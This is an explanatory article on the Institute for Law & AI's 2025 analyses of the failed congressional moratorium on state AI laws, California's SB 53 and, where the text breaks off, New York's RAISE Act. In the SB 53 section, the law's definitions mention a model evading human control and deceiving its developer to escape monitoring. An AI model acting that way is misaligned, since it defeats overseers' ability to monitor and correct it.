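# The Institute for Law & AI on federal preemption, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code in 2025

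## LawAI, federal preemption and the 2025 moratorium bill

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that studies the legal problems artificial intelligence creates and advises policymakers and companies on them. In 2025 much of its work in the United States concerned the dispute over whether the federal government should stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have done this. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July, and in December President Trump issued an executive order seeking the same result.

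LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project, which Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched after meeting at Harvard Law School in 2019. Its members looked for the areas where legal research mattered most, and worked on pandemic preparedness and institutional design before focusing only on AI, according to *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute's account of itself. Winter, an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, is the director. His staff page, *Prof Christoph Winter*, lists past work as legal adviser to the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. LawAI has one team for US law and policy, another for EU law, and a third for longer-range ideas such as AI agents built to obey the law.

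LawAI's publications index lists 33 research articles, 22 blog posts, 21 commentaries and a few longer reports. The commentaries are short notes on pending measures. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, the director of US policy, wrote most of the work on preemption, often quickly. Bullock's *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025) came out a day after a draft of the December order leaked. Bullock admitted not yet knowing whether the administration could lawfully withhold billions of dollars from states.

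### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer that it does from the statute's structure and purpose.

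The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a standard example of express preemption. Its text bars states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services, so a state law on air fares is void.

Implied preemption comes in two forms. In field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts treat a whole subject as closed to the states. Nuclear safety is one such subject, but the Supreme Court let California forbid new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the storage and disposal of spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic and unrelated to radiation.

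Conflict preemption can apply even where Congress has not taken over a whole field of regulation. Federal law overrides a state law when a person cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. An Arizona law allowed police to arrest people without a warrant on suspicion of an offence that made them deportable. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in 2012 because it let state police act as immigration officers in situations where federal law did not.

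Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override state laws on health, safety and welfare. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that in 2016 it suggested the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Most federal appeals courts that have since considered the question have agreed. The effect of an express ban on state AI laws would therefore depend heavily on its exact wording.

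The power to preempt state law comes from Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and Bullock explains that it generally cannot void a state law. A federal agency can preempt state law through regulations, but only if Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized it to. The order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 therefore relied on lawsuits and pressure over grants.

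### Why the ban travelled in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats in 2025. The main way around this is reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for changing taxes and spending that limits debate and lets a simple majority pass a bill. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions without a sufficient budgetary purpose. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed the rule after complaining in 1985 that a single reconciliation bill contained 122 extraneous items.

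The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out the rule's six tests. Two mattered most for AI. A provision fails if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, unless it is one of the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. It also fails if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy.

The second test calls for judgment, and the result can depend on how a provision is drafted. In 2015 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that most Americans carry health insurance. The Senate Parliamentarian, the chamber's expert on procedure, advised that repeal would break the rule. Repealing it along with a similar requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the Parliamentarian thought the change in national policy far outweighed the savings. Republicans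 then kept the requirement but cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. The Parliamentarian accepted that version, though some people argued that it had the same effect.

Formally, the Parliamentarian only advises. A senator has to object to a provision on the floor, and the presiding officer then rules. If the objection succeeds, the offending text is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Keeping the text takes 60 votes. In practice, Senate staff bring their drafts to the Parliamentarian beforehand, in a review known as the "Byrd bath", and rewrite whatever looks likely to fail.

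To pass a ban on state AI laws through this process, its sponsors needed to attach it to federal money. They chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion grant program that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divided the money among 56 states and territories in June 2023. The government "obligates" a grant when it commits the money to a recipient, and "deobligates" it when it withdraws the commitment. By June 2025 it had obligated the BEAD money, and states had spent some of it on administration and workforce training, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). States were counting on large sums that the federal government could still, in principle, take back.

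### The House text and the argument over it

The first version of the ban had no connection to BEAD. Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published it on 11 May 2025, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. The House passed the budget bill, with a somewhat longer version of the ban, on 22 May. The vote was 215 to 214, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *House Budget Reconciliation Package Passes by One Vote* (2025).

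Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any of their own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems entered into interstate commerce". Because the ban covered only enforcement, states could still have passed AI laws, and existing laws would have remained on the books unenforced.

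The bill's definitions were broad. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI and produces a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision. Read literally, this includes conventional credit scoring.

There were exceptions, but they were tighter than a quick reading suggests. States could go on enforcing provisions that carry a criminal penalty. Any other law had to meet three conditions at once:

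- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permitting in a way that helps its adoption.
- It placed no substantive requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law (one that does not single out AI) that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

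An ordinary consumer protection statute treats AI like everything else but does not speed its adoption, so it would have failed the first condition. Whether the ban covered such a statute at all depended on how a court read "otherwise regulating". The free-market R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* described the ban as covering laws that specifically target AI, although the bill was not worded that way.

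Supporters mainly argued that AI rules should be uniform across the country. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in Fortune (2025). He added that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives the federal government power over interstate commerce. The argument is strongest for small developers. A company with a large legal department can track fifty sets of rules, while a start-up may have to design its product to meet the strictest rules or stay out of some states.

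The main objection was that the ban came with no federal rules. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, wrote that it would have nearly wiped out state regulation aimed at AI "and replaced it with nothing". Moreno's point about interstate commerce is a good argument for a national standard, but the House text did not contain a national standard. A defender could answer that having no rules is also uniform, and that Congress chose this in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which cut federal regulation and barred the states from filling the gap. Bullock accepts that precedent but notes that governments had decades of experience with air travel by then, and that Congress displaced state law only on rates, routes and services. State rules on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing stayed in force.

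Bullock concedes that frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, so the federal government would ideally be its main regulator, and that rules written too early can lock an industry into a bad path. But as of November 2025, Bullock saw no significant burden on developers from the state laws then in effect, and therefore called the fear of overregulation speculative. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether to accept an immediate ban on state laws to prevent a patchwork that was still mostly a forecast.

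State officials of both parties opposed the proposal. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), a handbook from a group that opposed the moratorium, reports that 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a letter against it.

### The Senate drafts and the vote

Moreno had doubted that the House ban could get through Senate procedure. One reason for doubt was that the ban was hard to call a condition of the bill's spending. The bill appropriated $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems, and the ban would have bound every state regardless of that money. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the measure, also judged that a freestanding ban was unlikely to survive.

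On 5 June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different draft. It offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, on the condition that recipients pause state and local AI regulation, as Roll Call reported in *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The core of the ban hardly changed, but the Senate draft replaced the House's "no State" with "no eligible entity", BEAD's term for a state or territory that can receive a grant. Arnold and Bullock (2025) write in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that, under the Byrd Rule, the redrafted ban had to be a necessary term or condition of federal spending. The Parliamentarian approved a rewritten ten-year version, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

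The dispute then turned to how much money a state would put at risk. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, calculated that the new $500 million was only 1.2% of BEAD's $42.45 billion. If only the new money was at stake, a large state could turn it down and keep its AI laws. But Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that all BEAD funding was at stake, because the draft let NTIA deobligate money that states already had, and the AI condition would attach when the agency committed it again.

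Cruz denied this. In late June he revised the text and relabelled the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause" (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). He and Cantwell were still arguing about a newer amendment on 30 June. *The AI Moratorium*, LawAI's analysis of the June draft by Bullock and Arnold (2025), was closer to Cantwell's position than to Cruz's.

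In the days before the vote, the sponsors cut the pause from ten years to five. By then the Senate had reached the "vote-a-rama", the series of amendment votes that follows debate on a reconciliation bill. On the morning of 1 July it voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the AI language entirely. Cruz voted for it too, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). The Senate then split 50–50 on the budget bill, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in its favour. The bill became law on 4 July without the moratorium.

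The lopsided vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of preemption, because the moratorium's sponsor voted to remove it. The Parliamentarian had allowed the redraft under the Byrd Rule, so the rule did not defeat the measure either. On 20 November, less than five months after the vote, congressional Republicans began trying to add a preemption clause to the annual defence bill.

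## What LawAI said the moratorium would do

The moratorium never became law, so no court interpreted it. The best evidence of what it would have done is the wording of the drafts. Bullock and Arnold wrote three commentaries on that wording in June 2025, while the Senate was still changing it.

### Which broadband money was at stake

The Senate draft placed the ban in the statute that governs BEAD, the broadband grant program. Under the new subsection (q), a state that received a BEAD commitment after the bill's enactment could not enforce its AI laws for ten years. Subsection (p) stopped the Commerce Department from committing money to a state that was breaking the ban. The draft also changed subsection (g), on the withdrawal of grants, so that Commerce could take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that was out of compliance.

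Bullock and Arnold accept that (p) and (q) affect only states that take new money. Their argument rests on (g), which set no limit on when Commerce had awarded the funds or which appropriation they came from. A state that took even a small part of the new $500 million and then broke the ban, perhaps by mistake, could therefore lose its original grant too.

Cantwell used Utah as an example in her own document on BEAD funding. The state had a BEAD allocation of $317 million, and its laws already required businesses to disclose when consumers were dealing with generative AI. If Commerce had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the original funding, Utah would have received a little under $4 million. If Utah had taken this money and kept enforcing its disclosure law, then on LawAI's reading Commerce could have withdrawn the $317 million as well, more than 80 times what the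 state had gained.

If Utah had refused the new money, the ban would not have bound it, so it could have enforced the disclosure law without falling out of compliance. Bullock and Arnold still saw an indirect risk. Commerce could withdraw the $317 million for another reason, such as poor performance, and if it then awarded the money again, the new award would carry the AI condition.

Cantwell went further, arguing that Utah's entire $317 million would have stayed frozen until the state certified that it was complying with the ban, even if it wanted none of the new money. Subsection (p) also covered money "obligated for expenditures" of a "subgrantee", meaning a company that a state pays to build its network, and Utah had not yet committed its money to any such company. LawAI did not adopt Cantwell's argument.

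Cruz maintained that only the $500 million was at stake. A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast on 25 June that all the older money was already obligated and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the new funds. This is a fair reading of (p) and (q), but it does not deal with (g). By 30 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), Cruz's office had narrowed its claim to say that a state could lose existing BEAD money only if it took the extra money. In saying so, his office conceded LawAI's main point about states that took part.

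A former chief counsel of NTIA, the agency that runs BEAD, also doubted that the draft was as narrow as Cruz claimed. Weiner (2025), in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*, noted that drafters who wanted to reach only the new money could have referred to the subsection that appropriated it. She also pointed to NTIA's leverage over states, which could not spend most of their BEAD money without further approvals. The agency had changed the program's rules as recently as 9 June, and it might have added the AI condition at the approval stage regardless of the better reading of the text. States would have found this hard to challenge because BEAD decisions are exempt from the main federal statute on judicial review of agencies.

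In their first commentary for LawAI, Bullock and Arnold wrote that the new power "clearly and unambiguously" applied to all $42.45 billion. In a memo drafted on 26 June, they called this the most likely reading but "not 100% certain". The second wording seems better, because the conclusion depended heavily on reading several subsections together.

The text was also changing. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress read the draft much as Cantwell did. The Center later reported in an update that the version released on 27 June dealt with nearly every funding problem it had raised. Arnold and Bullock thought their concerns still applied to the text of 30 June, and Broadband Breakfast reported that day that a state that took new money and broke the ban could still lose its existing grant. So the last drafts may have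 reduced the risk for states that declined the new money, but probably not for those that took it.

### Whether companies could sue

Bullock and Arnold thought that AI companies, and not just the Commerce Department, could "probably" enforce the ban. If Commerce were the only enforcer, it could choose to leave a state alone. Subsection (q) provided that no state "may enforce" laws regulating AI, which is worded as a prohibition and gave the Commerce Secretary no discretion. Neither the draft nor the existing BEAD statute made withdrawing money the only remedy. The Airline Deregulation Act has similar wording, and courts have let airlines rely on it.

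LawAI's precedent was the Supreme Court case *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992). In 1988 the attorneys general of seven states warned airlines that leaving surcharges out of fare advertisements broke state laws on deceptive advertising. Texas then sent several airlines formal notice that it intended to sue. Before it did, the airlines went to federal court and won an order blocking enforcement. The Supreme Court upheld the part of the order on fare advertising. Texas could impose a penalty for each violation, so the airlines could not realistically break the law once to test it. But the Court cut back the rest of the order, because Texas had not threatened to sue over anything else.

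Arnold and Bullock said an AI company could have used the moratorium in two ways. If it feared that a state was about to sue, it could have asked a federal court to declare that the state could not enforce its AI law. If the state had already sued, the company could have raised the moratorium as a defence and asked the judge to dismiss the claim.

LawAI's quotation of (q) leaves out a phrase that weakens the comparison with airlines. The late June draft limited the ban to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after enactment. The first Senate draft, of 5 June, had no such limit, and the Center for American Progress treated it as a direct nationwide ban in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*. With the limit, the provision looks more like a term of a grant, which a state can turn down, whereas the Airline Deregulation Act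 gave states no such choice.

The Supreme Court has been much less willing to let private parties enforce the terms of grants. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center, Inc* (2015), care providers sued Idaho for higher payments under Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes. The Court held that the Supremacy Clause does not itself give anyone a right to sue. Judges have long had the power to stop state officials from enforcing preempted laws, but Congress can prevent them from using it. The Court held that Congress had done so here by combining a single remedy, withholding Medicaid money, with a payment standard too vague for judges to apply.

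Neither commentary on private suits discusses *Armstrong*, so how it would apply to the moratorium has to be inferred. The draft's only stated remedies were denying and withdrawing money. That counts against LawAI, because the Court treats one stated remedy as a sign that Congress did not want others. The absence of a clause excluding private suits therefore proves less than Bullock and Arnold suggested. But a judge can decide whether a state law regulates AI far more easily than whether a payment rate is "consistent with efficiency, economy, and quality of care". The Idaho providers also wanted the state to pay them more, whereas an AI company would be claiming that federal law protected it from state regulation, and *Armstrong* expressly recognises that courts can block state action on that ground.

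The second case is harder for LawAI. On 26 June 2025, the day Arnold and Bullock drafted their memo, the Supreme Court decided *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025). A Medicaid patient and Planned Parenthood had sued South Carolina for excluding Planned Parenthood from Medicaid. They sued under Section 1983, a civil rights statute that lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they could not use the statute this way, because the usual remedy for breaking a spending condition is to cut off the money, and private suits are possible only if Congress has clearly warned states to expect them.

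According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Court Rejects Private Challenges to Medicaid Provider Requirements* (2025), to create rights enforceable under Section 1983 Congress would need wording at least as specific as that of the federal nursing home law, which expressly lists residents' "rights". The moratorium gave AI companies no rights in such terms, so a Section 1983 suit would probably have failed. Neither a suit like the airlines' nor a defence depends on Section 1983, but the reasoning in *Medina* could apply to both, because the Court compared spending conditions to the terms of a contract. If the moratorium was only a contract term, a state that broke it would have risked losing its federal money, but its AI law would have stayed valid. LawAI's "probably" therefore looks too confident, though a company defending itself in court would have had a better chance than one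 that sued first.

The same requirement of clear warning might have helped states in the funding dispute. A state facing the loss of its original grant could have argued that (g) did not plainly state that this money was at risk.

Arnold and Bullock also thought that private suits broke the Byrd Rule, under which the ban had to be a necessary term or condition of federal spending. They accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be such a condition, but they thought a company's power to defeat those laws in court was not. The company has no part in the grant, the state cannot control whether it sues, and the suit may come long after the state has taken the money. The suit could also invalidate a state law without affecting federal spending.

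Arnold and Bullock proposed a simple fix, which was to specify that the moratorium could be enforced only by denying or withdrawing the new BEAD money. This would also have solved the funding problem, and it matched what Cruz said the provision already did. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Parliamentarian approved the AI provision on 27 June, but Arnold and Bullock believed that the question of private suits was still undecided. Their objection also depends on their reading of the case law, because there was no Byrd Rule problem to fix if courts would have rejected companies' suits anyway.

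### The Blackburn amendment and the ELVIS Act

On 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to keep state laws that protect recording artists and laws against child sexual abuse material. Their amendment halved the pause and listed kinds of generally applicable law that states could keep enforcing, including laws on child online safety and on the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the exempted laws had to address AI in order to carry out their broader purpose, and do so "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it.

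Bullock and Arnold published their analysis that evening, concluding that the qualification would probably defeat the exemptions. Their test case was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against the unauthorised use of people's voices. They argued that the law applies almost exclusively to AI systems and their outputs, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Because the qualification covers burdens that are undue "or" disproportionate, a court might find this burden disproportionate even if it thought the burden entirely justified, and so not "undue".

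The Act fits this description only in part. It extended Tennessee's existing protection for names and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones. The law firm Dickinson Wright wrote in *Suspicious Minds* that this could cover human impersonators such as cover bands. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), noted that one provision could be read to prohibit any unauthorised use of a voice, with or without AI. A different provision of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee 2023 HB2091* is much closer to LawAI's account. It makes people liable for distributing an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose is to produce an identifiable person's voice or likeness, if they know that person has not authorised it. Davis Wright Tremaine regarded this provision as aimed squarely at AI platforms. A court applying the amendment might have let Tennessee enforce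 the first provision and blocked the second.

LawAI's reading also depends on grammar. In simplified form, the exemption covered laws on several listed subjects "or a body of common law" that address AI without undue burden. The burden test could apply to everything on the list or only to the last item, common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Bullock and Arnold argued that a comma before the test strongly suggested that it applied to the whole list.

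That comma may not have been in the clause. Cantwell's press release on the amendment, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, reprints the clause with no comma after "common law". Its copy may not be exact, since it also has "purpose" where LawAI quotes "purposes". Bullock and Arnold's other argument is better and doesn't depend on the comma. They argue that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a test that applied only to common law would do very little.

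Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, shared LawAI's worry. It described the qualification as a loophole that left even the ELVIS Act under the moratorium, in a statement that Cantwell collected for the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The free-market R Street Institute took the opposite view in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the amendment only spelled out an existing exemption, and that the real danger was that states would stretch it to regulate AI under another name. But if the amendment changed nothing of substance, it would have saved the ELVIS Act only if that law was already "generally applicable", which is uncertain.

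Bullock and Arnold expected the new standard to produce a lot of litigation. The standard might also have made private suits harder to bring, because a vague standard was one of the two reasons the Supreme Court rejected the Idaho providers' suit. No court had to settle the matter, because the amendment was withdrawn on 1 July, the same day Cruz offered it on Blackburn's behalf, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn's office confirmed the deal was off.

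### What "generally applicable" means

The exemption for generally applicable laws had changed during June. The draft of 5 June, printed in full in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the House condition that such a law was exempt only if its primary purpose and effect was also to help AI. Cruz later released a revision that he said made clear "tech-neutral laws", such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property, were exempt, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. The exemption's reach then depended largely on which laws counted as neutral.

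In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, published in December, Bullock (2025) explained that there is very little agreement on which laws count as “generally applicable.” California's SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it imposes duties specifically on AI developers. The ELVIS Act is harder to classify. Bullock describes it as covering the reproduction of a voice by any technological means, though Tennessee clearly passed it because of AI. Laws that legislators wrote without AI in mind, but that burden it more than other technologies, are also hard to classify. LawAI found no case law that helped much in predicting how courts would treat either kind. Bullock expected courts to reach different answers and the question to take years to settle.

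Cantwell's release on the Blackburn amendment cites an Arkansas ban, in place since 1981, on telemarketers using automated systems to dial numbers and play recorded messages. Cantwell argued that the ban was not generally applicable, because it treats machines differently from human callers, and that the moratorium would therefore override it. The ban plausibly isn't generally applicable, but for the moratorium to override it, a court would have to treat a simple automatic dialler as AI or as an "automated decision system", which seems a stretch.

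The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more confident that generally applicable laws are a workable category. It describes them as laws that target a harm or a bad actor, whatever technology is involved. It argues that under the moratorium proposals, states would lose only laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. This reading does not match the 5 June Senate draft, where the words "primary purpose and effect" appear only in the exemption for laws that help AI. But a primary-purpose test would give judges a more definite standard if future bills adopted it.

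Cato also suggests clarifying that a state law does not become an AI regulation when the state updates it to cover violations committed with AI. This would probably protect the part of the ELVIS Act that added voices to Tennessee's older law on names and likenesses. The part on algorithms and software tools could still be disputed, because it targets the technology as well as the harm.

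## LawAI on California, New York and EU rules for frontier AI

A ban like the moratorium would have most affected state laws that regulate AI developers directly. In 2025 California and New York each passed such a law for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to draft a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, and four LawAI staff members sent it comments on 8 April.

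*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) contains three sets of comments, on which models a law should cover, on whistleblowers and on liability. Each set includes a note that the opinions are its authors' and not the institute's.

### What LawAI staff told California

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, support using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to decide which models a law covers, because it is fairly easy to measure, hard to disguise and a reasonable guide to what a model can do. But they worry that any fixed threshold will go out of date. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. Developers can also distil a large model into a smaller one that performs similarly, or let a model do more calculation when it answers. A dangerous model could then fall below the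 threshold, while models above it turn out to be manageable. SB 1047's final draft had no way to update its scope except for inflation.

Arnold and Bernardo accept that legislators have reasons to be wary of updating the definition, since companies need to plan ahead and an agency might stretch the law to cover ordinary chatbots or lack the expertise to revise it well. They recommend that a named, properly resourced body review the definition on a fixed schedule, and that a purpose clause limit how far it can change. One of their sample clauses would confine updates to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" and to models that substantially increase a specified risk.

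Arnold and Bernardo also recommend pairing compute with tests of what a model can do. Compute would be the first filter, and capability tests, which track risk more closely, would narrow the group. This would help exclude harmless models above the compute threshold, but it would do less to catch dangerous models below it, because they wouldn't reach the testing stage. They admit that distilled models are a real obstacle, and suggest that rules against specific risks may have to extend to them.

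The working group's draft seemed to suggest protecting employees who report lawful but risky conduct only if the conduct broke company policy. In their *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected that a company could then reduce its exposure by writing weaker safety policies. They preferred the standard for federal employees, who are protected if they reasonably believe that they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". California's general whistleblower statute already protected reports of law-breaking, so a new AI law that did no more would probably be redundant. Bullock and Arnold also wanted a secure state hotline or office for AI reports, with procedures for acting on them.

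LawAI's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) gives an example of the gap in whistleblower protection. A company's internal test shows that its new model, with some jailbreaking, can carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company releases the model with flimsy safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, so the company could perhaps fire an employee who reported it to a government agency.

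In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) disputed the draft's idea that insurance could make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. They argued that a company that never has to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it. Requiring insurance would not solve this, since premiums would reflect what the company might have to pay, not the harm its systems might cause.

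Weil and Arnold made a similar argument about transparency, using climate change as an example. The science has been reasonably clear for decades, but without a carbon price, fossil fuel companies and their customers do not pay for the damage. Weil and Arnold argued that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but that liability could serve the same purpose as a carbon price because it will generally be feasible to trace a harm to a particular AI system. They therefore warned against "safe harbors" that shield companies from lawsuits in return for light measures such as publishing safety information.

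Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is especially strong for extreme risks, where regulators do not yet know which precautions work. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent once the possible damage exceeds the company's value. The comments refer readers to Weil's academic work for a framework that deals with uninsurable risks.

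### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

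The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

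| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at release |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery |
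| Tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery |
| Send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

A critical safety incident usually involves actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

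SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and handles several other matters, and to follow it, but the law does not set a required level of safety. The developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, missing a required report or making false statements about risk. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

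### How SB 53 compares with the comments

Similarities between the act and the comments do not show that LawAI staff influenced the act. The act's findings credit the working group, which published the final version of its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. SB 53 was also already before the legislature in April, when Bullock and Arnold cited it as an example of a bill that protected reports of "critical risks".

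The whistleblower rules are the closest match. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a law or company policy. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send the employee monthly updates on any investigation.

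The protection is still narrower than the one Bullock and Arnold proposed. It covers only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on the general statute, which requires a violation of law. The danger must also meet the act's definition of catastrophic. The tester in LawAI's example would probably be a covered employee, but damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the act's $1 billion threshold. The tester would need reason to think that the loss of critical infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or that the company had broken another part of the act, for instance by lying about whether it followed its framework.

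The act also lets covered employees use an existing state hotline, and it requires the attorney general to publish anonymised summaries of their reports every year from 2027. It does not create the dedicated office for AI reports that Bullock and Arnold had in mind.

SB 53 partly follows Arnold and Bernardo's advice on updating definitions. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, with the aim of keeping them on models and developers "at the frontier". The law therefore includes the regular review and named reviewer they wanted, and something like a purpose clause. But the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy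 Forum, a think tank on data and technology policy. The final text reduces the danger of agency overreach but makes updates slower.

SB 53 leaves capability tests to the developer's own framework, so they affect what a company does about a model, not whether the law covers it. The law's definition counts only the compute the developer put into the model, so a distilled model could fall outside it even if it was about as capable as the original. The revenue threshold does follow another of Arnold and Bernardo's suggestions, that lawmakers ask less of some developers instead of arguing endlessly about a single cut-off.

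SB 53 does not require insurance, create a new right for injured people to sue over harm from a model, or provide a safe harbor. It states that its duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". Weil and Arnold therefore got what they wanted on safe harbors, but the stronger liability they favoured would have to come from the courts or another statute.

Bullock and Arnold warned that a whistleblower rule tied to company policy would encourage weak policies. The same concern applies to SB 53's penalties. The law fines a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less. The framework must address ten subjects, which limits this, but a developer can describe its approach to each in general terms.

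### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, before California had finished SB 53 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). The RAISE Act changed a good deal afterwards, so criticism of the June bill does not always apply to the current law.

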